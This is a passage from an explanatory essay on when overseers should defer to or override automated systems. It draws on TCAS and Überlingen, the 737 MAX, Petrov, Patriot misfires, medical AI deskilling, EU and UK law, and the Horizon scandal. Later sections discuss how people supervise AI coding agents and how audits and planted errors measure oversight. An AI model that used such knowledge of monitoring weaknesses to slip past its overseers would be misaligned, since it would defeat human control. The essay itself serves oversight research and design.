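All 71 people on the two aircraft died. A copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had seen the other aircraft, but the captain may not have known that TCAS would normally direct that aircraft the opposite way.

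The controller didn't know about either advisory. He was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. Maintenance work had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision.

If the Tupolev's crew had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level. The Tupolev's descent was fatal because the Boeing was descending too. An overseer who overrides one part of a coordinated system can therefore make a choice that looks reasonable but stops the rest from working.

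Judging the situation for themselves wouldn't have helped the crew much. The aircraft were closing at about 700 knots in the dark, too fast for either crew to work out the other's path by eye. The crew's manual was unclear too. One passage prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, while another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions.

The same conflict had nearly caused a larger disaster 17 months earlier, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people almost collided. James Albright (2012) notes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that when the German collision happened, international rules still didn't specify which instruction took precedence.

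Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says. The rule now in force, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, makes deference the default, with one narrow exception. Pilots must follow TCAS immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Even then, they may not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, so a crew that can't safely follow an instruction to climb may refuse it but may not descend. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

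### The Boeing 737 MAX

Deferring to the system would have been fatal in the two 737 MAX crashes. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, and it relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using read about 21 degrees too high, according to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee.

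MCAS began pushing the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps. The captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds after each correction. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller, and the aircraft dived into the sea within about a minute. All 189 people on board died, about 12 minutes after take-off.

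The crew could have stopped MCAS with two cut-out switches. But Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the false reading also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS without these other alarms. Like the child-abuse screeners with faulty scores, the captain seems to have kept correcting the system's output without identifying the fault behind it.

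After the crash, Boeing and American regulators reminded pilots about the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them when another sensor failed. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the hand wheel that adjusts the tail. They apparently switched the electric motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS, while American and French investigators thought the crew's failure to control the speed had also contributed.

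Both crews were right to intervene, but one didn't know which system was pushing the nose down, and the remedy the other tried no longer worked. Regulators required changes to MCAS itself before letting the aircraft fly again. The system now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show a steep angle, and can't push the nose down harder than pilots can pull it up.

### A missile warning in 1983

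Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites from a bunker near Moscow. His screen showed a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more, and gave the warning the highest reliability rating. A missile would take about half an hour to arrive, so he had only minutes to report the warning if Soviet leaders were to have time to respond.

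Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. Colleagues checking the satellite images couldn't see a launch. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as missile engines. No official investigation has been published, so the details come mostly from interviews with Petrov and his former commander.

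Petrov said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even, but it was probably much lower. Suppose the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Any alarm would then be ten times as likely to be false as real. If only 1 real attack in 20 would start with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few, the odds rise to about 200 to 1 in favor of a false alarm.

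Under a deference default, Petrov would have reported the attack as genuine. This might not have led to war, because his superiors still had to decide what to do and ground radar would have shown nothing. But if the attack had been real, his veto would have used up most of their time to respond. Under the veto rule, an overseer who is unsure may still be right to stop such a warning, because a nuclear war started by mistake would do so much harm.

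### Patriot batteries in Iraq

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Iraq-Kuwait border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew. Patriot uses radar to track and classify objects in the air, and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the board of inquiry's findings describes what went wrong.

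Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. It sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so its crew couldn't compare their display with the wider picture at headquarters. The crew, whose training had covered recognising threats more than false alarms, had about a minute to decide, and they fired. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

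The Tornado would have survived if the crew had needed independent evidence before firing, but a real missile might have killed them while they looked. If they had re-examined only the radar track, they would have been judging the same misleading data as the computer. A working link to headquarters might have given them the information the computer lacked, allowing them to reject its classification of the Tornado as a missile.

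The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions during the main fighting, while Patriot had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If Patriot had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only 1 mission in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets. The board found that Patriot was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving the crews more control.

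Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the US military academy's Modern War Institute, argues for almost the opposite. He thinks people are least reliable as a last check when decisions are fast and deadly. He wants commanders to decide in advance how to balance missed threats against civilian deaths, and operators to watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing each decision. He doubts that a stressed operator would do better than the system in a situation too new for it.

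Santoro's argument is convincing where operators have the same information as the system and no time to get more. It is weaker where they can wait, because they can stop an action without knowing the right answer. His proposal also wouldn't have saved the Tornado unless someone had already noticed that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as missiles, which nobody can learn from a pattern of errors before the first error happens.

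### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports can show how a kind of failure happens and how bad it can be. One well-documented crash is enough to prove that a single faulty sensor can bring down an aircraft. But accident reports, however many there are, can't show how often overriding a system ends badly, because they leave out the times when it ends well.

Accident reports alone can't show whether overriding warnings is dangerous, because they leave out the flights that ended safely. Suppose an airline has ten accident reports, and the crew had overridden a warning in seven and followed one in three. If crews overrode 7,000 warnings in total and followed 1,000, accidents happened after 1 in 1,000 overrides and 3 in 1,000 cases of deference. Even these rates wouldn't prove that overriding was safer, since crews might have overridden mostly the harmless warnings.

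The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches and landed safely in Jakarta. Their intervention is well known only because the next flight crashed. Their written report didn't mention the shaking control column or the switches, so the next crew couldn't learn from it.

Petrov was reprimanded at the time for failing to keep up his log, and his decision became public only years later. American officers also recognised false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980. These cases show that officers can catch false alarms, but nobody knows whether they would also dismiss a true one, because there has been no real attack. Successful deference attracts even less attention, because when a crew follows TCAS and the aircraft pass safely, there is no disaster to investigate.

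Routine records can supply some of the missing cases. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) examined how pilots responded to 1,373 resolution advisories from TCAS, the airborne collision avoidance system, using a year of European radar data that covered more than nine million flight hours. Eight seconds after an advisory, pilots had followed it correctly in only 38% of the cases assessed and were flying the opposite way in 34%. Among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, 55% of responses were correct at 12 seconds and 18% were in the opposite direction.

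Most of these incorrect responses must have been harmless, or Europe would have had many more collisions. About two-thirds of the advisories told pilots to level off, an instruction TCAS can give when a fast-climbing aircraft is already about to stop climbing at a safe distance from another. Disobeying is still risky when the danger is real. Slides by Blajev and Drozdowski, *TCAS RA not followed*, estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and by more if pilots comply.

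Pilots report fewer wrong responses than the radar study found. EUROCONTROL (Europe's air traffic organisation) and an airline association surveyed 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15% of advisories and flying the opposite way in 6%. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the radar study had a strict time limit and imprecise height data. But the gap suggests that some pilots respond wrongly without realising it.

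The most common reason pilots gave for not following a TCAS advisory was that they could see the other aircraft, which feels like information the system lacks. FlightGlobal reports official advice to follow TCAS anyway, because the crew may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The radar study found one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years, far too rarely to become good at responding. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

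Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts the designers don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the system and take over if it fails. People get worse at controlling a process by hand when they rarely do it. They also become slower to recall what they know about it, and they can't learn new strategies without trying them and seeing the results. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

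Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace some of the watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. The Überlingen controller, who worked at Zurich, had nothing on his screen to show that the visual alert was off.

The more reliable a system is, the less practice its overseer gets at intervening. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated process rely on skills they learned by doing the work themselves, which their successors may never acquire. An institution could therefore make deference the default, see its experienced staff catch the system's rare errors for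 ten years, and lose that protection as they retire.

### Finding polyps after using AI

Until recently there was little direct evidence that medical AI has this effect on doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that measured it directly, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examined patients' bowels with a camera. The centres had introduced an AI system to highlight possible polyps, some of which are adenomas, which can turn into cancer.

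The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second group.

The decline is unlikely to be due to chance, and its plausible range is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers didn't assign doctors at random to use AI, so something else that changed over those months, such as the season or the mix of patients, could explain it. The decline remained after they allowed for some differences between patients.

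Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The doctors performed 5,013 examinations. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
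| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but the researchers found no clear lasting change in either group. The apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappears after adjusting for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase, so the result depends mostly on the other four. These doctors were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

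For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. The Norwegian result therefore counts against a lasting loss as large as Poland's, but not against a smaller one. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with AI than without it. If they mostly ignored it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

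Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the AI is removed. This would reassure a hospital that plans to stop using AI, but not one whose system fails while its doctors are still used to having help.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection rates didn't fall after their hospital introduced AI, although the doctors' growing experience could have offset a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later examinations, but they studied only six doctors.

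Even a real loss of skill might be worth accepting. Suppose AI helps a hospital's doctors find polyps in 8 more patients per 100 when it is on, but relying on it makes them miss polyps in 6 more per 100 when it is off. The hospital then finds polyps in more patients than it did before adopting AI, as long as it uses AI in more than 43% of examinations.

### Keeping skills, or letting them go

Drills let people practise rare emergencies without putting anyone at risk. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in a classroom but never practised with it in a simulator, and the BFU recommended simulator or computer training for Russian crews. EUROCONTROL says regular simulator sessions make pilots less likely to disregard an advisory, provided the scenarios are realistic and come without warning. But instructors can only simulate failures they have thought of. Before the Lion Air crash, airlines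 couldn't have trained pilots to handle a faulty MCAS, because Boeing hadn't told them MCAS existed.

Rotation keeps people in practice by having them do some of the real work without the system. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control a process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Practising on real cases puts other people at risk. If the less experienced Norwegian doctors had switched AI off for one patient in ten, they would have missed polyps in about 8 patients per 1,000. A hospital could instead have its doctors practise on recorded examinations and then show them what they missed.

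Designers can also remove the need for a skill. Airbus offers a function that helps pilots fly a TCAS advisory correctly, including with the autopilot on. This should reduce wrong responses, but it gives pilots even less practice for when the function fails.

Some skills aren't worth maintaining. If a clinic's AI breaks down, staff can postpone routine examinations until someone repairs it, but a pilot can't postpone a landing. An institution can more safely give up a skill if the work can wait or a separate backup can do it. It may still misjudge how reliable the backup is. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam satellite signals.

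People who lose the ability to do a task can also lose the ability to judge whether a system is doing it well. A doctor who can no longer find polyps unaided is unlikely to notice when the AI starts missing them. A hospital that accepts this loss should stop relying on that doctor to catch the AI's mistakes, and should pay someone who still has the skill to recheck a random sample of examinations.

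## What laws and operators require of overseers

Many laws require a person to oversee automated decisions, so a hospital may have to keep a doctor in charge of an AI system even if it no longer relies on doctors to catch the system's mistakes. These laws rarely specify whether the overseer should defer or intervene by default, but you can usually tell from what happens if the overseer does nothing.

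### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 22 normally requires a human to take part before such a decision takes effect, which is close to an intervention default. The system can decide alone if a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person affected has explicitly agreed to it. These exceptions work like a deference default with a right of appeal, because the person affected can generally give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

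A lender could try to escape Article 22 by having a clerk approve every refusal its software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score.

A clerk who follows the software every time may not count as having taken part in the decisions, even if they defer because they have learned that the software is right more often than they are. If a lender required a minimum number of overrides, its clerks could meet that target by rejecting good decisions. A record of what each clerk checked would be better evidence that they took part.

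### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit, education and the courts. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to trained, competent people with enough authority to carry it out.

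Neither article generally requires the overseer to agree before a decision takes effect. The Act guarantees a power to override, but whoever designs or uses the system decides whether its decisions take effect by default. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, though the law can exempt police and border forces. If each checker confirms 20% of false matches and 80% of true ones, and they err independently, both will confirm only 4% of the false matches but only 64% of the true ones. The rule would then protect people from false matches at the expense of losing more than a third of the true ones.

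Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires overseers to have an ability, which a regulator can't easily observe. An inspector can see that a bank appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer would notice a bad decision. Training is weak evidence that they would, since the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

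Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to Bauer, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, including many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Until then, Bauer expects contracts to settle whether a human backup is real, if anything does. A firm that sells AI-assisted work could promise to pay the client if the work fails and the firm's staff don't catch the problem. Suppose a failure would cost the client €100,000 and the client could prove only half of all failures. The firm would have to promise €200,000 per proven failure to cover the client's losses on average. A court that awards only actual losses would cut this to €100,000. Some courts, including England's, will enforce a larger sum if it protects a legitimate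 interest, but Bauer knows of none that has accepted keeping human skill in reserve as such an interest.

### Britain's change of default

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but is now reversing the default for most decisions. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explains that the new law lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone, as long as the people affected can make representations, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. The Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the old protection would survive only for decisions using "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which the government has been phasing in.

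A British employer could therefore let software reject a job applicant and have a person look at the application only if the applicant objects. If the employer says a person makes the decision, that person must have a real part in it. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*, the data protection regulator's position on recruitment is that someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from a technology body for London's councils, adds that the review must be timely and competent. The Act also lets ministers define meaningful involvement in regulations, so a future government could change the standard without a new Act.

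People can't use a right to object if they don't know that software made the decision. Alex Sobel, who chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made it a central aim in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that people know when this happens. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published that September, calls for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. These are recommendations to the government and don't change the current rules.

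The committee also wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial would probably have failed this standard, since they justified their choices with the agent's own arguments. Crick adds that reviewers need permission and time to act on their view.

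### The presumption that computers work

Since 2000, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it has to prove that it worked. Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act barred courts from admitting a computer's records until someone had shown that it was operating properly.

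The presumption contributed to one of the worst miscarriages of justice in British history. The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, wrongly showed money missing from many branches. Courts relied on its figures to convict hundreds of sub-postmasters, the people who ran those branches. The sub-postmasters knew they hadn't taken the money, but few could say what was wrong with the software, and the Post Office and its supplier held most of the technical records.

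Deferring to a system by default is supposed to depend on its record, but the presumption covered any computer, whether or not anyone had measured its accuracy. Even a good record might not have justified a conviction. Suppose 50 of 10,000 branch managers steal in a given year, and the software is right about 99% of the honest branches but reports false shortfalls at the other 1%. It would report about 100 false shortfalls along with the 50 real ones, so about two-thirds of the accused managers would be innocent.

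Section 69 might not have saved them either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the person vouching for a computer didn't have to be an expert, and accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working. A Post Office manager could perhaps have said the same of Horizon. Defenders of repeal thought the old rule was a burden with little benefit. But Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* quotes research arguing that the Law Commission, which recommended repeal, misunderstood its own sources and ignored experts who wanted courts to focus on reliability. The Post Office was among the bodies that wanted repeal.

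In March 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption. Their amendment would have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that they withdrew it after the minister offered to address the problem through court rules. One of them, Lord Arbuthnot, cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He said that criminal courts in both countries continued to function under these rules.

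Officials worry about the cost of checking every computer in every case. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring this. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue. But the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made that June, contained nothing on computer evidence and left the presumption in place. A narrower rule could avoid much of the cost. The government has suggested covering evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

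EU civil law is moving in the other direction. Under a revised product liability directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. Bauer describes this as part of what remains after the EU withdrew a separate law on liability for AI. The presumption will help people suing over a faulty product, but not defendants in a criminal court.

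### Whether oversight rules assume too much

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm, or require human involvement to be "meaningful", as Washington State does for important decisions based on facial recognition.

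Green argues that all of these rules assume people can oversee algorithms reliably, which most research suggests they can't. Worse, the rules make bad systems easier to adopt. An agency that might have had to abandon an inaccurate or unfair algorithm can keep it by having an official approve the results, and can then blame the official when something goes wrong.

The EDPS briefing also warns against over-optimistic assumptions about oversight. These are some from its list, with the examples it gives.

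| Mistaken assumption | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A symptom checker used in a British health service missed signs of heart attacks |
| Its advice won't affect the person's judgement | Radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when an AI's suggestions were wrong |
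| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed an algorithm's score when deciding what to do with suspects |
| The overseer has real authority | In 2020 an algorithm cut about 40% of English pupils' predicted grades, and its advisory group couldn't change how officials used it |
| People and machines do better together | Boeing expected pilots to manage whatever the 737 MAX's software couldn't |

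The examples show more than one kind of failure. Better training might help the radiologists, but it would not have helped an advisory group that had no power. The EDPS therefore puts much of the responsibility on designers, who should build systems that detect cases they can't handle. For example, a welfare system could pass a claim to a person whenever the claimant's declared income conflicts with the records.

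Green instead proposes moving the main check from the individual official to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify doing so in writing and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. It would publish this justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Under this proposal, an agency shouldn't use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, even with a person in charge.

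Green's claim about people is a little too sweeping. The survey includes documents on Allegheny County's child-abuse tool, and the screeners who used it were fairly good at catching wrong scores. But the proposal doesn't depend on overseers always failing, because it only requires each agency to show that its own overseers succeed. Allegheny County could have tried to show this, though most bail courts would have struggled.

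A bigger difficulty is that some faults appear only after a system has been approved. Any review held before the software error in Allegheny County appeared might have missed it, and an AI system can change with every update. Green's rule also applies only to the algorithm, so judges who predict badly can carry on while a more accurate system waits for approval. An agency could reduce this imbalance by publishing the error rates of its existing process alongside those of the proposed system.

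### What a weak check can still do

Crick cites *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, which lists reasons to involve a person besides catching errors, including justifying decisions, taking responsibility for them and slowing the process down. An official who approves decisions without examining them closely still limits how many the system can make in a day. They may also refuse to take part in something plainly abusive, such as a list of people to investigate that contains only the minister's critics. If the official is named, someone who appeals also has a person to question.

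This is a fair reply to anyone who would abolish human approval because it catches few errors. It doesn't address Green's worry about false reassurance, since on appeal an agency can use the official's signature as proof that someone checked the facts. The agency should therefore tell the tribunal what the official did, even if the official only confirmed that the right form was attached.

### Loosening oversight in stages

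Operators often change the default as they gain experience with a system. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. A physician then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

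The pilot therefore starts with intervention as the default and later moves to deference with an audit. The early stages can rule out common errors but not rare ones. If 3% of prescriptions were wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no errors among the first 100 patients. Seeing no errors among 500 patients would rule out error rates above about 0.6% at the same confidence level. These figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake, but a physician who has just approved 80 good prescriptions may check the next one less carefully.

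The weekly sample has to catch problems that appear later, for example after an update. If an update made 1% of prescriptions wrong, a sample of 20 would have only an 18% chance of including a wrong one. That may be acceptable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and most mistakes should be easy to correct. Checking only 20 prescriptions a week would be reckless for a drug that can kill at twice the normal dose.

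### How people supervise AI agents

People who use AI agents often loosen oversight themselves. Coding agents such as Claude Code can ask permission before they edit a file or run a command, and users can turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure passed 40% among the most experienced. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

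Experienced users seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This could be good supervision, because they can follow the direction of the work instead of reading hundreds of harmless requests. It could also mean that they catch mistakes after the agent has acted. The interruption rate isn't enough to judge this, since it doesn't measure how many interruptions were justified or how many bad actions nobody stopped.

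Requiring users to approve each action may not protect them much. Anthropic has reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, but someone who says yes that often can easily stop reading them. Developers can instead reserve requests for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database, and let the agent edit files freely if the user can restore the old versions.

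### Audits and planted errors

An audit closely examines a sample of decisions after the system has made them. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and its staff have a minute to review each one. In the same total time, they could spend half an hour on each of 333 randomly chosen cases. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one error, and half an hour is long enough to find out what caused it.

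The audit would correct only three or four of that month's 100 errors directly, and quick review might well correct more. But if most of the errors have the same cause, such as a mistake in how the software reads dates, finding that mistake lets the agency fix the others too. Audits therefore work best when errors share a cause and can be reversed. If each error has a different cause or does permanent harm, the agency needs to catch it before it takes effect.

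Agencies that keep case-by-case review can measure how well it works by planting errors, as Neely suggested. Airports already do this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags and recording whether screeners notice. Seeing planted errors every day may also help reviewers catch more of the real ones, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among other objects in simulated baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. But reviewers who often see planted errors may also reject more good decisions.

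A small number of planted errors gives only a rough measure. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%. The agency also has to make sure that the planted errors look like real ones and that none takes effect. For example, it has to keep a fake debt notice from reaching a real person.

### Control at the design stage

Designers can also make some mistakes impossible. Nolla Health's AI can't prescribe a dangerous drug if there are none on the list of drugs it can prescribe, however badly it misjudges a patient. An agency could stop its software from billing anyone for a month before their first claim. These limits work however fast the system runs and don't depend on anyone staying alert, but they only prevent mistakes that designers foresee.

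Some faults can only be fixed at this stage because they are part of the method. Australia's Robodebt system often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. An official who checked the debt notice would have found the right annual income, correctly divided by 26. To stop the false debts, someone had to reject the averaging, ideally before the government sent the first notice.
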